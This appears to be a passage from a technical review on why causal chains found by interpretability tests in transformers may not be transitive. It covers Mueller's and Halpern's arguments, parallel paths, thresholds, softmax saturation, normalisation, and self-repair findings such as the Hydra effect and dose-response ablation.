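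*Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a definition of causation that requires this matching of contrasts. Every intermediate step on a path must change when the cause changes, and the step must itself be a cause of the outcome when its actual value is compared with the value it changes to. Removing the dog bite gives a right-handed press, so the actual press has to be compared with a right-handed press, and under that comparison it is not a cause. Lee and Bareinboim also give an algorithm for their definition, which they ran on random models of up to 20 variables. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of variables if the number of inputs per variable and the length of the longest path stay fixed. In a transformer, a late component reads from nearly all the earlier ones, so both quantities grow with the model.

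### Do chains in networks generally fail?

Mueller, who first raised the problem for interpretability research, used Halpern's conditions to argue that counterfactual dependence in neural networks will generally not be transitive. He thinks neither the conditions of Proposition 3.2 nor those of Proposition 3.4 are likely to hold in most networks.

Against Proposition 3.2, he argues that many neurons influence B at once, so probably no value of A *alone* makes B take a particular value. Against Proposition 3.4, he argues that there are too many paths. A layer of n neurons between A and C creates n paths, and the number grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. Two layers of 1,000 neurons create a million paths. He concludes that, by default, researchers should not expect transitivity unless B is a bottleneck, and he sees no reason in advance to expect bottlenecks among neurons,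 attention heads or learned features.

Mueller's paper does not compare this argument with Halpern's text in detail, and the comparison gives a different result for each reason. The argument from many inputs does not work as it stands, because Mueller writes the conditions as entailments, such as "A = a₁ → B = b₁", and leaves out the context. In Halpern's version, everything that A does not influence keeps its value on the present prompt, so A does not have to determine B alone. Suppose B is the sum of A and 999 other inputs, which A does not influence and which add up to 57 on this prompt, and let C = 2B. Raising A from 0 to 1 raises B from 57 to 58 and C from 114 to 116, so the chain holds even though B has 1,000 inputs. In any deterministic network, each value of A gives B exactly one value on a given prompt, so for every a′ there is some b′ that makes [A ← a′](B = b′) true.

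Activation patching gives a more direct reason to doubt that the conditions of Proposition 3.2 rarely hold, because it finds many early components that affect the output. The conditions amount to end-to-end dependence, so if they almost never held between distant components, changing an early component would almost never change the output.

Many inputs do matter in another way. If A is one of a thousand inputs, it will usually move B only a little, while a researcher testing the second link may move B a lot. Take a neuron that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold:

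- B = A + 5
- C = max(0, B − 8)

Suppose that A lies between 0 and 2 on all real prompts. B then lies between 5 and 7, and C is always 0. A researcher who changes A will see B change, and one who sets B to 10 will see C rise to 2. Both links pass their tests, yet no change in A within its normal range affects C. This is the same structure as the dog bite example, and a network could easily contain it. Setting A to 10 could change C, but no real prompt would give A that value, so whether A controls C depends on which values of A the researcher is willing to consider.

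Mueller's argument from many paths is sound but limited. A single neuron is hardly ever a bottleneck because so many paths go around it, so Proposition 3.4 doesn't guarantee transitivity. But transitivity can still hold without that guarantee, and Halpern says explicitly that effects along several paths need not cancel.

As a rough calculation, suppose that A reaches C by 100 independent paths, whose effects add up and are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. If a researcher finds that the path through B contributes +1, the total effect of A on C has about an 8% chance of being zero, a 50% chance of being positive, and about a 42% chance of being negative. The chain therefore seldom breaks in the strict sense that A has no total effect on C, but knowing this path's effect reveals very little about the total, including its sign. Training does not choose paths at random, so the effects in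 real networks may cancel much more or much less than this. How often their chains fail has to be measured, because it does not follow from Mueller's argument.

He also anticipates the objection that exact zeros are rare because networks are continuous. He replies that the same problem arises with effect sizes, since A may strongly affect B, and B may strongly affect the output, while A has very little effect on the output. This claim is weaker than general non-transitivity, and it is well supported by the threshold and temperature examples, which both behave this way. It is enough to justify his advice to treat each arrow in a circuit as a local claim unless there is evidence for a broader one.

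At least one later circuit paper, *Skill Path* (2024), accepts that testing A to B and B to C does not verify A to C. It attributes this to the route from A to C involving more than B. That explains the boulder example but not the dog-bite example, which has only one route.

### Why a bottleneck is not enough

The dog bite example also conflicts with the exception that Mueller allows. He writes that one may assume end-to-end dependence if the intermediate node is a bottleneck "and/or can be determined by A". The press is a bottleneck, but the explosion does not depend on the bite. The boulder example conflicts with the second condition, because the boulder entirely determines whether the hiker ducks, but end-to-end dependence still fails.

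Requiring both does not help if "determined by A" means only that A fixes the value of B, because the bite completely fixes the value of the press. A must be able to set B to a value that would change C. Mueller's list of Halpern's conditions includes full control, so the error is in the summary, but a reader who remembers only "bottleneck" will trust chains that fail.

### The residual stream as a bottleneck

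Mueller suggests that a chain in a transformer would be transitive if B were the entire residual vector, because all the information in a layer ends up in the residual stream. He notes that such a large unit is hard to interpret, and leaves the idea for future work.

The architecture gives him some support. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. A program generating text usually also stores the keys and values that attention heads have computed at earlier positions, but *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) argues that this store carries no information beyond what is in the stream, since the model computes all of it from residual vectors.

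Each token position has its own residual vector. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that an attention head reads the vectors at its own position and all earlier ones. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) notes that later heads can recover what a component wrote at one position many layers earlier.

Whether one vector is a bottleneck then depends on which layer the researcher takes it from. Suppose A is the output of a layer-2 head at the word "John". At the end of layer 2, the vector at "John" is a bottleneck, because the head's output has not yet reached any other position. By the end of layer 9, it may no longer be one, because a head in layer 5 may have copied the information to the last word of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. A bottleneck at layer 9 has to include the vectors at "John" and at every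 later position.

Even this larger set of vectors does not satisfy Proposition 3.4, because a single head is far from having full control of it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the matrix through which a head moves information has a low rank, so the head can write only to a small subspace of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a residual vector has 768 dimensions, and one head can move it in at most 64 independent directions. Later layers respond nonlinearly and can bend this 64-dimensional set of possible changes, but they cannot make it fill a 768-dimensional space.

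*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) contains a measurement that shows how selective heads can be. It concerns the task of completing "Mary and John" sentences, and a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes prompts by whether the first or the second of the two names is the one repeated. At the last word of the prompt, the outputs of most heads and MLP layers had only a small component along this direction. The only heads whose component differed between the two kinds of prompt were the S-inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name. Any other head at that position changes the vector when a researcher patches it, but does not itself write the change that matters here. (The measurement covers only what each head writes directly, so an earlier head could still move the direction by way of the S-inhibition heads.)

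If B is the whole residual vector, both links will almost always pass their tests. Patching nearly any head changes the vector, because the head's output is added to it. Replacing the vectors at all positions with those from another prompt changes the model's output, because it replaces everything that the later layers receive. If these two results were enough to trust a chain, nearly every head would count as important for nearly every behaviour.

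The chain becomes reliable if the contrasts match. To match them, a researcher can patch the head, record the vectors at every position after some later layer, and paste them into a fresh run on the original prompt. Since these vectors together form a bottleneck, the output will be exactly the same as in the patched run. But the researcher could already measure the end-to-end effect from the patched run, so the chain adds no information about it.

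## What in a layered network breaks causal chains?

In a linear network whose nodes are single numbers, a causal chain can break only if a second route cancels the effect of the first. Each link multiplies a change by a nonzero weight, so a change that travels along one route never shrinks to zero. Transformers have many routes between almost any two components, and a change can also vanish along a single route because the components exchange vectors and respond nonlinearly.

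### Parallel paths

The effects along separate paths in a linear network add up to the total, as in the earlier two-path example, however many paths there are:

total effect = Σ over paths (product of the weights on the path)

Take three nodes with these equations, and raise A from 0 to 1:

- B = 2A
- C = 3B − 5A

If A feeds into B with a weight of 2, B feeds into C with a weight of 3, and A also feeds directly into C with a weight of −5, then raising A from 0 to 1 raises B from 0 to 2. The path through B adds 6 to C and the direct path subtracts 5, so C rises by only 1. A researcher who tested only the links from A to B and from B to C would expect C to rise by 6. If the direct weight were −6, changing A would have no effect on C. If it were −7, raising A would lower C, even though both links through B are positive.

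Because transformer layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, every layer has a path around it, called a *skip connection*. Suppose two linear layers, W₁ and W₂, each add their output to a vector x:

(1 + W₂)(1 + W₁)x = x + W₁x + W₂x + W₂W₁x

Each term on the right is one path. The term x skips both layers, the next two terms each pass through one layer, and W₂W₁x passes through both. Without the skip connections, only W₂W₁x would remain.

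Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, described image-recognition networks with skip connections as collections of paths. A network of n blocks, each with a skip connection, has 2ⁿ paths from input to output, and half of them avoid any given block. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks, with an attention block and an MLP in each of its 12 layers. A head in the first layer therefore has 2²³ routes to the logits (about 8.4 million), not counting those through other token positions, and one of these routes skips every block in between. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that if B is a single attention head, a route around it can also run through the other heads in its layer.

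Veit and colleagues also deleted single layers from trained networks. In VGG, an older design without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance, because every layer is a bottleneck. In a residual network with 110 layers, deleting most single blocks made no noticeable difference. (Accuracy registers only whether the final answer is right, so the deletions may have changed a good deal inside the network.)

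Paths carry different amounts of influence. In a network with 54 blocks, Veit and colleagues measured the gradient along individual paths, which is how much a small change at one end would affect the other. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. More than 95% of the paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but paths through more than about 20 contributed very little gradient in total. A long chain therefore runs alongside shorter paths that each tend to carry more influence.

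In a nonlinear network, the weights on the paths also vary from prompt to prompt. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply the output of each block Fᵢ by a small number λ and expand the whole network as

z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) + …

where z is the vector that enters the first block, and block j comes after block i. The terms in λ² correspond to paths through two blocks. Instead of a constant weight, each contains the derivative F′ⱼ(z), which is how strongly block j responds to a small change in its input when the input is z. Since z depends on the prompt, two paths can offset each other on one prompt and reinforce each other on another. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) avoids part of this difficulty by inserting extra modules into GPT-2 small. These make the graph strictly linear for the MLPs and for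 the part of each head that determines what information it moves.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found strong cancellation between direct and indirect effects in the language model Pythia-12B. They compared prompts that pair Barcelona with Spain and Beijing with China, and measured how much individual neurons affected the model's prediction of the country. For two neurons, the direct effect on the output was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so the indirect paths must have cancelled most of it. They singled out these extreme cases because a faster approximate method had badly underestimated the neurons' effects. Among all neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77. The cancellation also tended to depend on the pair of prompts.

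A path can even favour an answer that the model does not give. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, describes a one-layer model that correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest weight on the path from "IN" to the logits through the residual stream supports the ending "utions" instead, so the rest of the model has to outweigh it.

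Offsetting paths are not always accidental. A later component may respond to an earlier one by opposing its signal, or may perform the earlier one's function when a researcher removes that component.

### Writing in one direction and reading in another

If B is a vector, a chain can break even in a linear network with a single route, because nonzero matrices, unlike nonzero numbers, can multiply to zero.

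Suppose the residual stream B has two coordinates. A writes to the first, and C reads only the second:

- B = (A, 3)
- C = 2 × (second coordinate of B)

Raising A from 0 to 1 changes B from (0, 3) to (1, 3), so A affects B. Replacing B with (1, 5) from another prompt raises C from 6 to 10, so B affects C. But A does not affect C, because A changes only B's first coordinate and C depends only on the second. This is the same mismatch as in the dog bite example. The false chain disappears if the researcher treats the two coordinates as separate nodes.

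In a transformer, a component can write along any direction in the residual stream, and a later component can read along any other. Multiplying the first component's write matrix by the second's read matrix gives a *virtual weight* that connects the two directly. If this weight is zero, the second component does not respond directly to what the first wrote. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a summary of the paper by Elhage and colleagues, notes that heads can easily avoid interacting because each uses only a small subspace of the stream.

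Some artificial transformers separate their components completely. Tracr, for example, compiles short programs into transformer weights. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that it stores each variable in its own orthogonal subspace, and that each operation reads only the variables the program gives it. Suppose one operation writes the variable *length* and a later one reads only *position*. The first operation affects the residual stream, and the stream affects the second operation, so a test of each link will pass whether or not the first operation affects the second.

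Trained models have too little room for such a clean separation. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and each can use 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so only 12 heads could have subspaces entirely to themselves. Some heads must overlap, unless most use far fewer dimensions than they could. Even two directions chosen at random in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so a component that reads along one picks up about 4% of what another writes along the other. A mismatch in a trained model therefore usually weakens a causal chain rather than breaking it.

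A virtual weight of zero between A and C rules out only direct influence. A layer between them may read from the direction A writes to, then write its result to the direction C reads from. This forms a causal chain from A to C, but a test of the whole residual stream will not identify that layer as the intermediate step.

### Thresholds and saturation

Nonlinear components can break a causal chain even if every node is a single number and only one route connects A to C. Suppose C = max(0, B − 2) and A can move B only between 0 and 1. Patching B to 4 with a value from another prompt raises C to 2, but changing A leaves C at 0 because B never exceeds 2.

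The same chain can hold on a different prompt. If another input has already raised B to 1.5 and A adds 1, B reaches 2.5 and C rises to 0.5. The equations are the same, but A now pushes B past the threshold. Finding a broken chain on one set of prompts therefore doesn't show that the network never uses that chain.

Attention heads have a flat region at each end of their range. To decide how much information to take from each token position, a head gives every position a score, and the *softmax* function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. As Kramár and colleagues note, if only one score changes, the weight on its position follows an S-shaped curve. With two positions, one of which has a score of 0, the weight on the other is

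weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Lowering the attention score from 8 to 6 reduces the attention weight only from 0.9997 to 0.9975. Lowering the score from 1 to −1 reduces the weight from 0.73 to 0.27, a change over 200 times as large. An early component that shifts the score by 2 may therefore have no noticeable effect through a head that already attends almost entirely to one word, while a patch that shifts the score by 10 moves the head's attention elsewhere.

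The same thing happens at the low end of the curve. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. Raising the score by 3 brings that weight to only about 0.02, and raising it by 6.9 brings it to about 0.5.

This matters when researchers learn a direction in activation space and intervene along it instead of replacing the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that intervening along a learned direction can produce score changes that ordinary patching does not. In its experiments, ordinary patching kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, but the effects of learned interventions outside their intended route ran largely through attention weights. A test of the link from B to C that uses a learned direction may therefore pass because of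 a change in attention that no natural change in A would produce.

Adding the same amount to every attention score also leaves the softmax output unchanged. Scores of 2 and 0 give the same weights as scores of 5 and 3, so a component that raises every score by 3 changes the softmax input but not the attention weights.

Kramár and colleagues found signs of saturation while testing *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient. In Pythia-12B, this method greatly underestimated the effects of many of the vectors from which attention heads compute their scores. Actually patching these vectors often changed the attention weights substantially, which suggests that the heads had started in a flat region of the softmax, where the gradient is close to zero. A small change in an activation has almost no effect there, even though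 a large change can have a substantial one. Recomputing the softmax and using the gradient only for the later steps corrected most of the errors.

The nonlinearity that distorts an effect is often outside the component being patched. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as a patch grows. For MLP neurons in three model families, the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimated effects with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a component's own activation function whether its signal will meet a threshold later in the network.

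### Normalisation

A normalisation layer rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before each attention block or MLP reads it. If a component doubles the vector's length without changing its direction, the next block receives the same input as before. Layer normalisation, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the vector's entries, so a component that added the same number to every entry would change the stream without affecting any later component or the logits.

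Normalisation can also create influence between directions that are otherwise separate. Suppose it divides a vector by its length, and C reads the second coordinate. If the stream is (3, 4), its length is 5 and C reads 0.8. If A removes the 3, the stream becomes (0, 4) and C reads 1, so A has affected C without writing to the coordinate that C reads. This effect is usually weak in a long vector with many other contributions, because one component changes the length only slightly.

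Normalisation also dilutes each addition to the stream as the stream vector gets longer. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 10 turns the stream by about 5.7 degrees, but adding it to a stream of length 100 turns the stream by only about 0.6 degrees. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that the stream of Llama 3.1 70B grows rapidly from layer to layer, while the layers' outputs grow more slowly. Relative to the stream, each layer's contribution was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers.

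### The objection that networks are continuous

Most of the exact zeros above depend on particular weights. A direct weight of −6 cancels the path through B, but a weight of −5.99 leaves an effect of 0.01, and there is no obvious reason for training to settle on exactly −6. Many language models also use smooth activation functions instead of hard thresholds. Zhang and Wang note that softmax is also smooth, as is normalisation unless all the entries of the vector are equal. In a smooth network whose weights are not specially arranged, a component will almost always have some effect on everything it has a path to. One could conclude that non-transitivity is a problem for yes-or-no causes, such as boulders and dog bites, and has little to do with neural networks.

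To see how much the objection establishes, we can replace the hard threshold with GELU, the smooth function that GPT-2 uses in its MLPs. GELU(x) is x multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With C = GELU(B − 2), the values are:

| B | C with the hard threshold | C with GELU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.95 |

Smoothness makes A's effect on C nonzero, as the objection predicts. Raising B from 0 to 1 through A lowers C by 0.11. But testing the second link by patching B from 0 to 4 raises C by 2, a change about 18 times as large and with the opposite sign. The chain is therefore no more informative about what A does to C than it was without smoothness.

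Mueller replies that strong links are compatible with a very weak end-to-end effect. He suggests this can happen, for example, if A also triggers a mechanism that nullifies B's effect on the output. He adds that when researchers apply a threshold to draw a circuit, they turn continuous effects back into a binary graph, and the original fallacy applies again.

A causal chain can fail without exact cancellation if a researcher ignores effects smaller than some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2, B = 2A, and C = 3B + wA, where w is the direct weight from A to C. Raising A by 1 raises B by 2, and that change in B alone raises C by 6, so both links count. The total effect of A on C is 6 + w, which is smaller than 2 in absolute value when w is between −8 and −4. Without the threshold, the chain fails only when w = −6.

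A discrete output can also break a causal chain. Suppose the logit difference between "is" and "are" is 4, patching B lowers it to −1, and patching A lowers it to 2.5. If the researcher records only which verb the model prefers, patching B changes the answer and patching A does not, even though patching A reduces the difference by more than a third.

The objection is therefore correct about exact zeros, and Mueller is right that circuits seldom depend on them. But his reply makes the failure depend partly on the choice of threshold, since a chain that breaks at a threshold of 2 may hold at 0.5. A researcher can avoid this by reporting the size of the end-to-end effect alongside the effect expected from the separate links.

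The choice of nodes can also reintroduce exact zeros. Many researchers use as nodes the features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of features, most of which are zero on any given prompt. Zhang and Wang note that its encoder contains a hard threshold or keeps only the most active features. A small change in an earlier component can therefore leave a feature at exactly zero, even if the language model is smooth throughout.

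### Measured influence between layers

Csordás and colleagues used ten school-level maths problems to measure how strongly whole layers of Llama 3.1 70B influence one another. They ran the model normally, ran it again with one layer skipped, and compared what each later layer added to the residual stream in the two runs. For each pair of layers, they recorded the largest relative change across all token positions and problems.

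Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but the second-half layers mattered just as much for the model's predictions. They appear to affect the output mostly directly. A chain from one of these layers through another to the output would usually be weak at its first link, even though both layers affect the output.

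The researchers also skipped layers only at earlier token positions and looked for changes at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few special layers near the top. The output of most late layers at one token therefore contributes little to how the model processes later tokens.

Csordás and colleagues also isolated the direct link between two layers by subtracting the earlier layer's contribution from the later layer's input, without letting the change spread through the layers in between. When they looked only at influence on later tokens, strong links were sparse and did not always connect nearby layers. Skipping the earlier layer can change the later one a lot even if their direct link is weak, because the layers in between pass the change on.

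Neither experiment counts broken chains, which would require comparing the effect across each link with the end-to-end effect for the same three components. Recording the largest change also makes influence look stronger than it typically is. And a large change in a layer's output need not affect the answer, since it may lie in directions that no later component uses.

Not every model divides into an influential first half and a weakly connected second half. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) repeated the layer-skipping measurement on models trained on protein sequences. Skipping an early layer usually changed the layers after it more than skipping a late one did, and in a model with 15 billion parameters, much of the second half had little effect on subsequent layers. However, the models that do not generate sequences strictly from left to right also had a region of weak influence near the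 beginning. In one of them, ESM3, skipping layers anywhere in the first half tended to change later layers only slightly.

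## Do trained language models offset their own effects?

In several trained language models, researchers have found components whose effects partly cancel. An early component raises an answer's score, and a later one reads the early one's output and lowers that score. The early component therefore has two routes to the outcome, with opposite signs, as in the boulder example. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, in the circuit that completes the "Mary and John" sentence with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call the task *indirect object identification* (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

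### Heads for and against the same name

The last stage of the IOI circuit contains three types of attention head. *Name mover heads* attend from the end of the prompt to the name that should come next and copy it, which raises the logit of "Mary". *Negative name mover heads* lower that logit. *Backup name mover heads* do little of this copying on ordinary IOI prompts, but start to promote "Mary" when an experimenter removes the name movers. Researchers label each head by its layer and its number within that layer, counting both from zero, so L9H6 is in the tenth of the model's 12 layers. L9H6 and L9H9 are name movers, and L10H7 and L11H10 are the negative name movers.

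When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the backup heads became more active and the negative heads lowered the logit for "Mary" by less. Both changes offset part of the loss, so the drop in the logit difference understated the name movers' contribution.

McDougall and colleagues explained part of this in 2023 by showing that L10H7 lowers the logit of a token that the model is already predicting if that token has appeared earlier in the prompt. They called this *copy suppression*. The name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, and L10H7 responds by lowering the logit of "Mary". Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so L10H7 suppresses it less.

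In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) use a simple example of this kind of opposition, which they call *erasure*. An early component adds x to a logit, and a later component that depends on it adds −0.7x, leaving 0.3x. Removing the early component also removes the later one's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

A researcher who tested this chain one link at a time would get the sign of the early component's effect wrong, as with the offsetting paths in the previous section. When x is 1, they would infer from the two links that removing the component raises the logit by 0.7, but removing it lowers the logit by 0.3.

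A backup head seems to work differently. It resembles the assassin's supervisor, who does nothing unless the trainee fails to shoot. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate the two patterns with a toy model in which the output is x + f, where x is an early component that normally equals 5 and f is a later component's response to it:

| | Normal run | Run with x set to 0 |
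|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Backup | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

In both rows, removing x leaves the output unchanged. A researcher can tell the two cases apart only by checking whether, in the normal run, the later component already opposes x or is idle.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues were the first to study such compensation systematically in a larger model. They gave a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 prompts that require factual recall, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer by converting the layer's output directly into logits, and its total effect by replacing its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts.

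McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since replacing a layer's output should also disrupt the later layers that use it. The total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts. In one example, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. Several late MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's logit, lowered it less. They named the increase in a later attention layer the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads.

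To measure total compensation, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. At layer 23, where the pattern was clearest, a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly adds 1 to the logit would therefore have a total effect of only about 0.3. When they removed an earlier attention layer, much of the compensation came from other attention layers, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLPs that had stopped lowering the answer's logit.

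These results concern one model, one type of prompt and whole layers, which may contain several components doing different things. The Chinchilla model compensated even though its developers had trained it without *dropout*, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. This ruled out Wang and colleagues' suggestion that backup heads arise from dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that ordinary training might occasionally break components and so have the same effect as dropout.

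### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda asked whether the same thing happens when researchers remove a single head on ordinary text. They define *self-repair* as the change in the correct next token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

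Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the text it was trained on, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and did similar tests on models from other families. On the 2% of tokens where a head had its largest direct effect, many heads in later layers showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

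One is the final normalisation. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the residual stream shortens the stream, so rescaling it to a standard size increases everything that remains. If the normalisation divides by S before the removal and by S′ after it, then for a head in the last layer of a model with nothing else downstream,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

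Suppose the original logit is 15, the head directly contributes 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the stream so that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct contribution, even though no later component has responded to the removal.

It is harder to say how much self-repair comes from normalisation. Rushing and Nanda report that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, with the figure for each token limited to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere in the paper they say it explains up to around 30% of the *self-repair*, which is a different quantity. For a head with a direct effect of 1 and self-repair of 0.5, normalisation would offset about 0.3 by the first description and at most about 0.15 by the second. They advise treating the estimate as evidence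 that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

The other mechanism is reduced opposition from neurons, as in the example with −0.7x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, offset at least 10% of the direct effect of head L30H8 in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed with the prompt. When the researchers removed a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

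Rushing and Nanda also doubt that backup heads exist mainly to stand in for missing ones. On a wider range of text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even when every other head is intact. They also start to copy names in the IOI task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that both kinds of head respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the earlier heads usually deal with it first. Under this *iterative inference* hypothesis, each layer improves on the prediction so far, so a later layer has more to do when an earlier one has done less. The hypothesis does not explain every case, since informal observations by Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model does not compensate for the loss of some heads with basic functions, such as copying repeated sequences.

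### Varying the signal instead of removing it

Removing a component only allows a comparison of the network with and without it. If a later component changes when an early one is removed, the later one may have switched on in response, or it may have been responding in proportion to the early component's signal all along. The preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tries to distinguish the two by changing the early component's signal in steps.

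In the main task, a model classifies a statement as true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. For example, one statement might place the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the other in Rome. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, each tested on between 478 and 598 pairs that it classified correctly. The outcome is the verdict margin, the average logit of the correct verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens.

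In each model, one or two neurons in the middle or later layers carry much of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these the *core*. Giving the core the activation it has on the partner statement reduces the total margin by 53% to 57%, depending on the model. To change the signal gradually, they set the core to

m + λ × (a − m)

where a is its activation on the present statement, m is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and λ is the *dose*. If the core's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 4. A dose of 1 leaves the activation at 6, a dose of 0.5 gives 5, a dose of 0 gives 4, which no longer distinguishes the two statements, and a dose of −1 gives the partner's value of 2.

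At each dose, they measured how much a later direction supports the verdict. A *direction* here is a single neuron, an output channel of an attention head, or a similar unit that writes along a fixed line in the residual stream. They overwrote the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had moved the core by the same dose in the opposite sense, and recorded how far the margin fell. A fall means that the direction was supporting the correct verdict, and a rise means that it was opposing it. They found that this contribution roughly follows a straight line between doses of −1 and 1:

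contribution = own part + slope × dose

A direction's own part comes from routes that do not involve the core, and its slope measures how strongly the direction responds to the core. A direction with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, and one with a positive slope is a *relay* because it passes on some of the core's support.

A neuron in layer 31 of Mistral has an own part of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. In the unmodified model, where the dose is 1, the line gives a contribution of −0.79, so the neuron opposes the correct verdict. The line gives −0.39 at a dose of 0 and about 0.01 at −1. The measured values for true statements were −0.77 at a dose of 1 and 0.02 at −1. On the straight-line account, about half of the neuron's opposition in the unmodified model was a response to the core, and that response weakened and then reversed as the core's signal did. Comparing only the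 two measured values could give the mistaken impression that the neuron was compensating for damage to the model.

### How well the law fits

Of 81 directions that the core can reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. Inclusion in the 68 required a nonzero slope but not a linear response. Still, a line fit most directions well, with a median R² between 0.82 and 0.91 in the four models when true and false statements could have different own parts.

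After fitting the lines to doses of 1, 0 and −1, Ahmad and colleagues measured the responses at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. But the new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve would have predicted the responses fairly well. A quadratic curve through the original three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, after adjusting for measurement precision. The line fitted badly for another layer 31 neuron in Mistral, whose effect was among the strongest against the verdict. It predicted that neuron's responses at the new doses no better than the neuron's average response did.

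The law also stops working at larger doses. Past −1, the core takes more extreme values than the partner statement produces, and the responses of most directions level off. The law is therefore a good approximation only within the core's natural range, which is all the researchers claim.

The results fairly strongly support the central claim that this opposition exists before any removal. If a direction switched on only after the core's signal had gone, its contribution would stay constant as the signal began to weaken. Instead, the contributions of most of the 68 directions changed smoothly as the dose fell from 1. The base models, before instruction tuning, also contained the main counterweights and responded in the same way.

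A counterweight can still support the correct verdict overall, because only the part of its effect that depends on the core works against that verdict. For example, one direction in an attention head of Mistral has an own part of about 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it contributes about 0.22 in favour of the correct verdict in the unmodified model. Similarly, a backup head could appear idle in a normal run because its own support and its opposition to the name movers cancel, and begin to contribute once the opposition disappears.

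Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair has a single explanation, although Rushing and Nanda had thought it too varied for one. The experiments Ahmad and colleagues ran do not establish this. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out a component that is unresponsive in the normal model and switches on only after a removal.

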